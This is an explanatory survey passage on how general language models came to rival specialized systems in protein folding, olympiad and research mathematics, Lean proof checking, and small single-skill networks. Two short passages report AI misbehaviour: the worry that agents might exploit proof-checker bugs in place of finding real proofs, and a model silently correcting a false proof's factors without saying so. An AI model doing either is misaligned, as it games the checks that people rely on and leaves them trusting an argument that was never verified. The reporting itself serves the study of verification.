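In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, an overlapping team (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect with a gentler method. They started from the same general model, Qwen3.5-9B, and trained only a small set of added weights on 12 questions about each of 1,000 proteins, such as whether two positions touch. The model's average on ten tests of spatial, scientific and other reasoning rose from 45.1% to 48.3%, with a gain on all ten. In a control that matched answers to the wrong proteins, the average fell slightly, so the gain depended on real structures and not just on practice with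 the question format. Another general model, Gemma, gained nothing from the same questions.

The two experiments differ in many ways, so the reason for their opposite results is uncertain. The most likely reason is the amount of retraining. Calpha's team changed all of the language model's weights over two billion tokens, enough to overwrite other skills, while the second team made a small adjustment. Fable 5.2 is some evidence that a large model can learn a great deal about proteins and stay general, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its training data was protein sequences or what it might have learned instead.

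Fable 5.2's results also show that modeling sequences well is not enough to fold proteins well. It continued unfamiliar sequences better than any open protein language model in Tu's test and folded proteins best among the 12 coding agents, but it scored only 24.1 without databases. It probably lacks practice at turning sequences into structures. Such practice was enough for Lu and Bau's chat model. No company has yet shown a broadly trained model that folds proteins without templates as well as AlphaFold 3, but the evidence so far points more to missing training than to the design of language models.

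## How did general models overtake specialized systems in olympiad mathematics?

General models have overtaken specialized systems in mathematics, though not in chess or protein folding. This first happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, spread over two days with four and a half hours per day, and an answer without a proof earns little. In July 2024 two specialized systems from Google DeepMind finished one point short of a gold medal. A year later, two language models reached gold working in ordinary English. By November 2026 general models, some of them working with mathematicians, had settled problems that had been open for up to 167 years.

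### How AlphaGeometry solves a problem

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues published in January 2024, alternates between a symbolic engine and a language model. For example, suppose that triangle ABC has a right angle at A, and M is the midpoint of its longest side, BC. The task is to prove that M is equally far from A and B. Geometry engines usually have this textbook theorem as a built-in rule, but this example assumes that the engine has to derive it.

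1. The engine applies all its rules to the figure until nothing new comes out. It finds that MB = MC and that the angles at B and C add up to 90°, but nothing about the length of MA.
2. The language model receives the problem and proposes an extra point, N, the midpoint of AB.
3. The engine starts again with N in the figure. MN joins the midpoints of two sides, so it is parallel to the third side, AC. AC is perpendicular to AB, so MN is too. Triangles ANM and BNM therefore have right angles at N, share the side MN and have NA = NB, which makes them congruent. It follows that MA = MB.

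If the engine had got stuck again, the language model would have proposed another point, and so on until the proof was complete or time ran out. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that deduction alone cannot add a new object to a figure. A person or a program has to guess which of the unlimited possible points will help.

The language model learned to guess helpful extra points from synthetic examples, because people have written few olympiad proofs in a form that a program can read. A program drew random figures and ran the engine on each one to deduce every fact it could. It then picked a fact and traced the deduction backwards to find which parts of the figure the proof had used. Suppose a figure contained A, B, C, M and N, and the engine used N to prove that MA = MB. The fact can be stated without N, so the program would leave N out of the question and put it at the start of the answer,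 which produces one example of a helpful extra point. Trinh and colleagues made about 100 million synthetic proofs this way, and about 9 million of them contained such a point.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2022. The best earlier program had solved 10, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 26. This score alone doesn't show how much the network contributed, since *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a fast engine with randomly chosen extra points also solves 25.

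AlphaGeometry could only handle problems written in its own geometry language, which covered 66% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the language to cover 88% for AlphaGeometry 2, described in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They added problems about moving objects, for example. Together with a faster engine and more synthetic data, the extended language raised the share of all the 2000 to 2024 problems solved from 54% to 84%.

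### How AlphaProof learned from a proof checker

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, works on a much wider range of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Someone writing a Lean proof types one command at a time, and Lean shows the goals that remain to be proved. For a statement about every whole number n, the induction command creates two goals, proving the statement for 0 and proving that if it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1. If a command doesn't apply, Lean returns an error. The proof is finished when no goals remain and the kernel, a small program that Lean's users trust, has checked the whole proof.

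This makes proving a theorem like playing a board game. The remaining goals are the position, a command is a move, and the player wins when no goals are left. Google DeepMind could therefore combine a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's training method. The network suggested commands, a search tried combinations of them, and the network trained on every proof that Lean accepted.

A chess program can practise from the same starting position millions of times, but a prover like AlphaProof needs many different problems. A fine-tuned version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the training set at 80 million formal problems. Translation errors did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement, which AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving.

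For hard problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations on the problem and trained on them until it could prove the original. For example, an easier variation of a problem about all real numbers might ask only about whole numbers. This was an extreme form of specialization, since it adjusted the model's weights to suit a single problem.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the two systems together solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five of 609 students solved. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

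AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds by adding one point. The problem involves a triangle ABC, the centre I of the circle that touches all three sides, and the midpoint L of side AB. The language model proposed a point E on the line BI, with angle AEB a right angle. L is then the midpoint of the longest side of the right-angled triangle AEB, so by the theorem proved above, it is equally far from A and E. Triangle ALE therefore has two equal sides, and it has the same shape as another triangle in the figure. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped to grade the proofs, said that finding non-obvious constructions like this was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

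The systems worked under easier conditions than the students. People translated all six problems into formal language by hand, because a mistranslation, though harmless in training, would have meant solving the wrong problem in the competition. The systems also spent up to three days on some problems, while students had four and a half hours for a whole session.

The achievement was evidence against the view that machines were decades away from olympiad proofs. It did not refute the claim that a neural network alone could not produce them, since AlphaProof depended on a proof checker as AlphaGeometry did on its engine. In the same announcement, Google DeepMind mentioned an experiment with a Gemini-based model that worked in ordinary language, without translating problems into a formal one, but said only that the results showed great promise.

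### Gold in ordinary language

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich that tests language models on new contest problems, evaluated the leading public models within days of the July 2025 Olympiad. Each model made 32 attempts at a problem and chose its best one, and human judges graded the proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 13 points out of 42, below the 19 required for a bronze medal.

On July 19, OpenAI announced that an unreleased reasoning model had scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly the gold threshold. Three former IMO medallists had graded its proofs. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, graded by the IMO's coordinators. Both models solved five problems and failed on the sixth, in combinatorics.

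| System | Olympiad | Problems given in | Computing time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | Formal language, after human translation | Up to three days | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as MathArena tested it | 2025 | Ordinary language | No contest limit | 13 |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | 2025 | Ordinary language | Contest time | 35 |
| Advanced Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | Ordinary language | Contest time | 35 |

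MathArena's finding was correct for public models used in the way it used them, but within a few days it was clear that it implied little about language models in general. Part of the gap came from how the models were used. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had the same Gemini 2.5 Pro that had scored 13 check and revise its own proofs over many rounds, and obtained correct solutions to five of the six problems. Their first version gave the model small hints on two of the problems, such as a suggestion to try induction, so the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of their procedure.

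### How general were the gold-medal models?

Google's model had special preparation, which Luong and Lockhart (2025) describe in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The team gave it extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and instructions that included hints on how to approach IMO problems. The model also explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before settling on an answer. The IMO confirmed that the proofs were correct but did not review the system that produced them.

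Extra training on proofs and hints about IMO problems made the advanced Gemini more specialized than the public model, but it was still far more general than AlphaProof. It was a language model that could discuss other subjects, and it read the problems in ordinary language, as the students did. Students also prepare in much the same way, by working through old solutions and learning which approaches tend to succeed. The training on proofs should also help with mathematics far beyond the olympiad, whereas the hints were useful only for this contest. Nobody has published a test that removes these aids one at a time, so their importance is uncertain.

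OpenAI attributed its own result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and said it used no method made for the task. It gave fewer details than Google, so these claims were hard to check. In August 2025 it reported a gold-level score at that year's programming olympiad, the IOI, using general reasoning models that it had not trained for the contest. This supports its description, although programming and mathematics contests reward similar skills.

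Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis discussed the two IMO results in a joint essay in July 2025, days after the announcements. They were impressed, but they had doubts about matters that nobody outside the two companies could see, including how the systems worked and how far their skill would extend beyond olympiad problems. Those were fair questions, because olympiad problems always have solutions that a clever student can find within hours.

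The results refuted one claimed limit of deep learning, that a network cannot produce olympiad-level proofs without a symbolic engine or a checker. They were also evidence against Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning on its own was the wrong tool for reasoning. The language model wrote each line of reasoning and combined the results without hand-written rules for which steps of a proof were valid, although exploring several solutions in parallel could be considered a form of search.

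### What happened to the specialized provers

Specialized provers also continued to improve, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes several that followed AlphaProof. Harmonic's Aristotle combined a fine-tuned proof-searching model, the kind of tree search used in Go programs, and a component that reasons in ordinary language. It reached gold level on the 2025 IMO problems with proofs in Lean. On the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for North American undergraduates, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

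General models were level with the best specialists in points at the 2025 Olympiad, but they needed no human translation and finished within contest time. The two kinds of system were already merging. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, is the general coding agent Claude Code with a set of tools for using Lean. Once a broadly trained model had access to the same checker as the specialized provers, it could write formal proofs at their level, and AlphaProof's approach of building a separate network for Lean no longer looked necessary.

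### From contest problems to open ones

Research problems are a harder test than olympiad problems, since a model cannot know in advance that a short solution exists. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own work. They had solved all ten but kept the answers encrypted for about a week so that no model could have seen them. OpenAI judged that an internal model had probably answered at least five correctly. Google DeepMind's Gemini-based research agent, Aletheia, answered six correctly according to most of the experts the company consulted. The companies were partly grading their own results, and experts disagreed about some answers.

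This test was soon out of date. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the next nine months. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its language models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company settled the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams gives the number as 706, while Quanta Magazine counted 377 and noted that most of them came from a single prompt. In these cases a language model found the argument, and specialized provers like AlphaProof had no reported part in it.

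### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with a quantity such as speed becoming infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a version of the problem that the prize's terms allow.

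According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), mathematicians at OpenAI directed a group of 10,000 agents that ran on an unreleased model. By the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found their proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available general model, took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. If the agents had the whole argument before the translation began, Lean confirmed the proof but did not guide the search for it, whereas it did guide AlphaProof's search.

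The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. Across all the problems OpenAI tried in the same effort, the total was 300 billion tokens, which Willison prices at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rate. At that rate, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI has not published the internal model's real cost or how much of its training was mathematics.

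Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been pursuing a similar approach for almost a year. They used Claude and Codex and built on an idea of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In mid-August they made their own breakthrough, on the related Euler equations. OpenAI began its effort on September 1 after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work and that the proofs differ significantly. It could not exclude that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

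This slightly weakens the case that the machine did it all unprompted. A company that hears a rumour that someone has solved a problem learns that the effort may pay off, but it doesn't get a proof. In the November announcement that came with the Riemann result, Alpöge and Buckmaster presented a stronger version, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao found the write-up readable but still incomplete.

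### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It says where the zeta function equals zero, and so determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the statement to a large family of related functions.

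Unlike the Navier–Stokes proof, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took an expert and a general model months of work together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's note on how they divided the work. Mathematicians proved an analogue of the hypothesis long ago in a setting called function fields. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, builds a function that equals zero many times over at each point of interest, which limits how many such points there can be. Counting repeated zeros requires derivatives, but nobody can differentiate whole numbers in the ordinary way.

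Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he found the right setting to try them on the real one. A chain of theta lifts, operations from an advanced part of number theory, replaced the repeated zeros. For a calculation involving the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge thought that this alone would astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

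Alpöge and Claude, a general model, produced the proof together, and they also wrote it out in Lean. Nobody has tested whether Claude could have found the proof alone or with a less expert partner, and Alpöge's account is the only evidence of who did what.

The proof surprised forecasters. Kai Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still about 2035.

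Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including building better AI. His argument resembles Hofstadter's claim about chess but is more careful, because he considers the method as well as the achievement. Williams suggested instead that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. He imagined models that can prove the hardest theorems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

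The record so far fits a middle position. Mathematics has exact tests, so it is easy to generate training problems and reject wrong answers. The coding agents that tried to fold proteins had no such test. Progress from Riemann should therefore carry over most easily to tasks where somebody can build a good checker, but it is unclear how many tasks are like that.

### What Lean still adds

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Torres reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody could have refereed that in a reasonable time. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release.

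The certification rested on four checks, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out the week before. The formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. The code had to compile, and dozens of people reported that it did. It had to prove that exact statement, which two independent comparison tools confirmed. The proof was also not allowed to exploit a bug in Lean, so it was run through several checkers written by different programmers.

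The last check, by a proof checker, has become more important as AI has improved. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen any agent do this without being asked. He wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, relative to the usual axioms of set theory. The Lean community used con-leche to check the Riemann proof.

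Lean contains no neural network and finds no long proofs by itself, so it does not compete with general models. It gives them a check they lack, one that doesn't require trusting the model that wrote the proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and which was not yet ready for publication. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. People cannot yet rely on Masullo's draft, but they can rely on Alpöge's proof without having read it.

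When a model writes both a paper and a Lean proof, a successful Lean check does not show that the paper's argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the proof in Lean. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the original expression is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written argument was right.

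Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds the size of a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. The researchers do not say the paper is wrong. The Lean code still proves the main theorem, but each step of the written version needs ordinary refereeing.

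Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a careful translation of any particular paper. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to check the translation, as people did for the six problems of the 2024 Olympiad. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it was short, famous and already in Mathlib. In mid-November, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run his tests on many of the results OpenAI released in October.

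## What does a small network trained for one skill prove?

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof relied on a symbolic engine or a proof checker, so their success left open what a network can do alone. Other researchers have trained small networks, without search or a symbolic engine, on a single skill that critics had named as a weakness of deep learning. Success shows that a network can learn the skill, and often that it can use the skill without help. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training on questions and answers would teach the skill, because a network may be able to *represent* a skill, meaning that some setting of its weights would give the right answers, while ordinary training never reaches that setting.

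### Symbolic integration

Differentiating a function means finding its rate of change, and integrating reverses this. The derivative of x² is 2x, so an integral of 2x is x². Differentiation follows a few mechanical rules, but integration is much harder, and a full description of the best-known algorithm for it takes more than 100 pages. In 2019 neural networks had a reputation as good at approximate, statistical problems and bad at exact work with symbols. Lample and Charton tested that reputation at Facebook in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019).

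They treated integration as translation from one sequence of symbols into another. They wrote operators before the things they act on, so that 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) became + 2 × 3 + 5 2, which needs no brackets. A six-layer transformer learned from about 80 million pairs of functions and integrals, which came from three generators:

- **Forward.** A program wrote a random function and asked SymPy, a free algebra program, to integrate it. If SymPy succeeded, the pair went into the training set.
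- **Backward.** A program wrote a random function, differentiated it and swapped the two. Starting from x² sin x, it got 2x sin x + x² cos x and stored that as the problem and x² sin x as the answer. Differentiation always works, so this method could supply integrals that no algebra program could find.
- **By parts.** If f and g are the derivatives of F and G, then ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG. A program that already knows that the integral of sin x is −cos x can take F = x and G = sin x, and learn that the integral of x cos x is x sin x + cos x.

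On 500 backward problems, the network's first answer was right 98.4% of the time. Mathematica, with 30 seconds per problem, solved 84.0%, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. The network's score rose to 99.6% when it produced 50 candidates and a program checked each one by differentiating it. Only the first-answer score is evidence against the claim that networks need help, because using a program to pick the right answer from 50 candidates is a small search. Symbolic programs also produced the network's training data, so the result does not show whether a network could learn integration without them. A network trained only on forward examples integrated some functions that SymPy could not, so it did more than copy SymPy.

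Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called this impressive but thought the claim to have outperformed Mathematica "very much overstated". The test problems, like half of the training examples, came from the backward generator, so they were long expressions with short integrals. Mathematica's developers had little reason to work on such rare problems. Every test problem also had an answer, but most complicated functions have no integral in terms of the usual functions. On those, the network would produce a wrong answer while Mathematica would give up. Davis was almost certain that the network couldn't integrate 1/(x² + a²), a textbook exercise, because its training contained no letters besides x. It also couldn't have recognized that sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) is a complicated way of writing 1.

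Lample and Charton's own figures support the complaint about the generator. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 50 candidates.

| Training examples | Forward problems | Backward problems | By-parts problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward only | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| All three kinds | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

A network trained only on backward examples learned, among other things, that integrals are shorter than the functions being integrated. In forward problems, the integrals tend to be longer. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reports that later checks found up to 74% of the test expressions differed from a training expression only by a constant or a sign.

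The most damaging evidence came from very easy problems. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested the trained network on simple variations of problems it could solve. It integrated 26x⁴² correctly but not 88x⁴². It integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, but for their sum it answered x²⁰⁵/205. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a student who knows that rule and can integrate both terms can integrate their sum. On sums of two powers of x that the network could integrate separately, its first answer was wrong 85% of the time. On sums of four, it was wrong 99.8% of the time.

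One error shows that the network had learned roughly what integrals look like but not how to multiply a constant by x. The integral of −136 is −136x, but the network produced x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which simplifies to −128x. On one set of failures, it gave its wrong first answer a probability of about 94%, so a longer search through its guesses would have helped little.

General models now do well on integrals. *LADDER* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 80% and the older GPT-4o 42% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Most human entrants score between 15% and 30%. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, gave 1,000 integrals with random coefficients to several small general models. Four models from the Qwen family, the smallest with 4 billion weights, solved 99.7% to 99.9% of them after writing out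 their reasoning. Lample and Charton's network had struggled with random coefficients, though the two tests used different functions.

*Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026) collected about 1,500 difficult integrals and found that frontier models did well on their own but solved more when an algebra program checked their answers and sent failures back. In one case, both the algebra program and the language model failed on a problem until the model rewrote it in terms of x + 2. The general models are also expensive. GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $56 per 100 integrals, while Lample and Charton's network typically took less than a second for each.

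### Recombining known parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks did not explain a property of human thought they called systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In a symbolic system, one rule with two slots covers both sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could just as easily learn one sentence without the other. They allowed that a network might happen to behave systematically, but thought that nothing about networks guaranteed it. They also accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, but thought that the symbols would then explain the systematicity.

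In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands in simplified English. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times over. Networks learned to translate the commands into actions, and *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarizes the results. The networks were almost perfect on new commands picked at random. But when the training data contained "jump" only by itself, the best network got about 1% of combinations such as "jump twice" right. Networks also did badly when the test needed longer sequences of actions than any in training. A child who knows what "walk twice" means and learns the word "jump" can understand "jump twice" without being taught it, but a network can fit the training data perfectly while treating "jump" as a word that only ever appears alone.

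Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, tried a different kind of training called *meta-learning*, in which a network practices on many small problems to become good at learning new ones. "Jump" might mean the action for walking in one round and the action for looking in the next. Because the meanings kept changing, memorizing them was useless, and the network had to work out each word's meaning from a few worked examples in each round and combine it with the others. The network then passed several of the SCAN tests, but not the one with longer action sequences.

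Lake and Baroni extended the method in *Nature* in 2023. They taught volunteers made-up words, some for coloured circles and others for operations, such as showing a circle three times. After a few examples, people interpreted new phrases correctly about 80% of the time. A transformer trained on many such invented languages scored about the same and made similar mistakes. It also had error rates below 1% on several SCAN tests, but it still failed on longer sequences.

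*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) points out that meta-learning for SCAN requires someone to build a family of practice languages with nearly the same structure as the test language. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports that the 2023 network still failed to combine parts reliably in several examples. Both objections are fair, and they limit what the result proves. The result shows that a network without built-in symbolic rules can learn to behave systematically given the right practice. It does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why a mind would *have* to be systematic, because the network needs carefully designed lessons to become systematic.

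In this case a general model succeeded first. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reached 99.7% on SCAN's test of longer sequences with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained on text and code, without extra training. Their prompt contained 14 examples showing how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those in order, for instance "jump left", then "jump around left", then "jump around left twice". With the usual method of showing worked reasoning in the prompt, the model scored 16%. SCAN had been public for four years and might have been in the model's training data, but the 16% score suggests that the model could not simply recall the answers.

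The model had help. People designed the method of decomposition, and a small script expanded the shorthand in which the model wrote its answers. The model was the first to solve the longer sequences only if hybrid systems are excluded. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* notes that a 2020 system that used a network to work out a symbolic grammar had perfect scores on them.

### Long multiplication

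Multiplying long numbers needs only times tables, addition and care. To multiply 47 by 36, a person works from the right:

1. 7 × 6 = 42, so write 2 and carry 4.
2. 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, so write 9 and carry 4.
3. 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, so write 16. The answer is 1692.

A language model that has to multiply two numbers and answer at once has nowhere to write the carries. The middle digits of the product are the hardest, because each depends on many pairs of digits from the two numbers and on the carries from the right.

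In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, four-digit numbers 4% of the time and five-digit numbers never. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplication problems, it did well on the sizes it had been trained on but almost always failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen in training instead of following a general procedure.

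One theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a model's chance of error in multiplication approaches certainty as the numbers get longer. Long multiplication by an n-digit number produces n rows to add up. If each row independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all the rows are right is about 82% for 20 rows and 37% for 100. The theorem assumes that the error rate per row stays above some fixed level however long the numbers get. It also applies to people who never check their work. A model that cuts its error rate to 0.01% per row gets all 100 rows right 99% of the time, so the theorem doesn't rule out accurate multiplication at any particular length.

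Yuntian Deng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a much smaller network could do better. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, to write out the intermediate steps of a multiplication before the answer. Then they removed the steps a few at a time, continuing to train after each cut, until the network wrote only the answer. It multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while the same network with ordinary training could not multiply numbers longer than four digits. Both versions had the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so the network's size and design did not prevent it from learning the longer multiplications.

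*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), by Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues, examines a network trained in this way. The network stored products of pairs of digits at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them to compute later digits. An ordinarily trained network never developed this storage. It learned the digits at the ends of the answer but got stuck on the middle ones. Small changes to its weights no longer reduced its errors, even though much better weights existed. When the researchers also trained it to predict the running total for each digit, it learned to multiply without seeing the written steps.

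*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how people lay out the problem. Each step of school multiplication uses two digits and a carry, all close together on the page. Distant digits have to interact only because the network receives the two numbers as a single line of text. This fits Bai's findings, since either a better layout or a better training signal could save the network from having to discover the distant connections by itself.

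General models have improved at multiplication mainly by writing the steps out. Deng tested OpenAI's models without tools in 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o struggled beyond 4-by-4-digit problems, o1 managed about 9 by 9, and o3-mini did well up to about 13 by 13. Deng's small network matched o1 at a tiny fraction of its size and without writing any steps. Newer general models very probably go further, but recent tests without tools are hard to find. Any model that can run code multiplies numbers of any length exactly, so developers have little reason to test it without code.

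### Hard Sudoku

A more recent small specialist, the Tiny Recursive Model, beat much larger models at Sudoku. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described it in *Less is More* (2025). Its Sudoku version has about 5 million weights and only two layers, but it runs many times on the same puzzle, keeping a draft answer and a set of internal notes. In each round, it updates the notes six times and then uses them to revise the draft, which makes seven passes through the network. It does three rounds before its training program scores the result, for a total of 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers of calculation, and the whole cycle can then repeat.

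The network trained on 1,000 very hard puzzles and reshuffled versions of them, then solved 87.4% of 423,000 others. An earlier small network with 27 million weights, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, solved 55.0%. Its developers reported that the large reasoning models they tried, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, solved none.

When Jolicoeur-Martineau computed the weight adjustments from only the last of the repeated steps, the score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. The network had the same size and depth, so the loss came entirely from the training method. Replacing one part with attention, the standard mechanism of language models, cut the score from 87.4% to 74.7%. The best version therefore has a part that suits a grid of fixed size, which makes it a poor guide to how a general model would do with the same training.

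Others have since raised the score. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) credits a researcher named Dillon with two methods that reach about 97%. One runs several trained networks and uses the answer from whichever stops first, which works because a network that stops early is usually right.

It is uncertain whether general models have caught up unaided, because nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test with the leading models of late 2026. If they can write and run code, they can easily match the small network, since a short program that tries digits and backtracks solves any ordinary Sudoku. Chollet's ARC test provides better evidence. In 2025 a version of the Tiny Recursive Model scored 8% on its second edition, more than most large models of the time. General models later came close to human level on that edition.

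### What a network can represent and what training finds

The small networks show that a practical training run can find good weights for these skills. This is more useful than showing that networks can represent the skills, which was never in much doubt, since even Marcus accepted that they could represent any finite mapping.

Ordinary training can miss that setting in two ways. With multiplication, the network gets stuck and never fits its training examples. With SCAN and integration, it fits them almost perfectly but learns something other than the rule. Many settings of the weights give the same answers on the training examples but different answers elsewhere, and Welleck and colleagues suspected that training does not necessarily lead to the simplest one. Telling these settings apart takes different examples, a different network or a different way of training, not more time on the same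 examples.

The more a small network's developers had to know beforehand, the less its success should change our expectations for other networks. Jolicoeur-Martineau supplied puzzles with their solutions and a network suited to refining an answer. Lample and Charton needed millions of correct examples, which they could easily generate by differentiation. Lake and Baroni needed a family of languages like the one in the test. Deng's team needed the steps of the multiplication method. A network that learns a method from written steps is no evidence that training could discover a method that nobody knows. Davis saw no sign in Lample and Charton's success with integration that deep learning would be enough for reasoning in everyday situations, because few real-world problems come with a program that can produce endless correct examples.

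His caution was reasonable, but general models later acquired much of the reasoning he had in mind, largely without the special recipes. Developers trained them to write out their work, so they no longer had to produce a long product or an integral in one go. A model that writes down each carry does not need the storage that Bai found inside the small network. The meaning of "ordinary training" therefore changed between 2018 and 2025. A critic could be right about the training methods of the day and still be wrong about neural networks a few years later, as happened with SCAN's longer sequences between 2018 and 2022.

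## How much of a hybrid system's success is due to its neural network?

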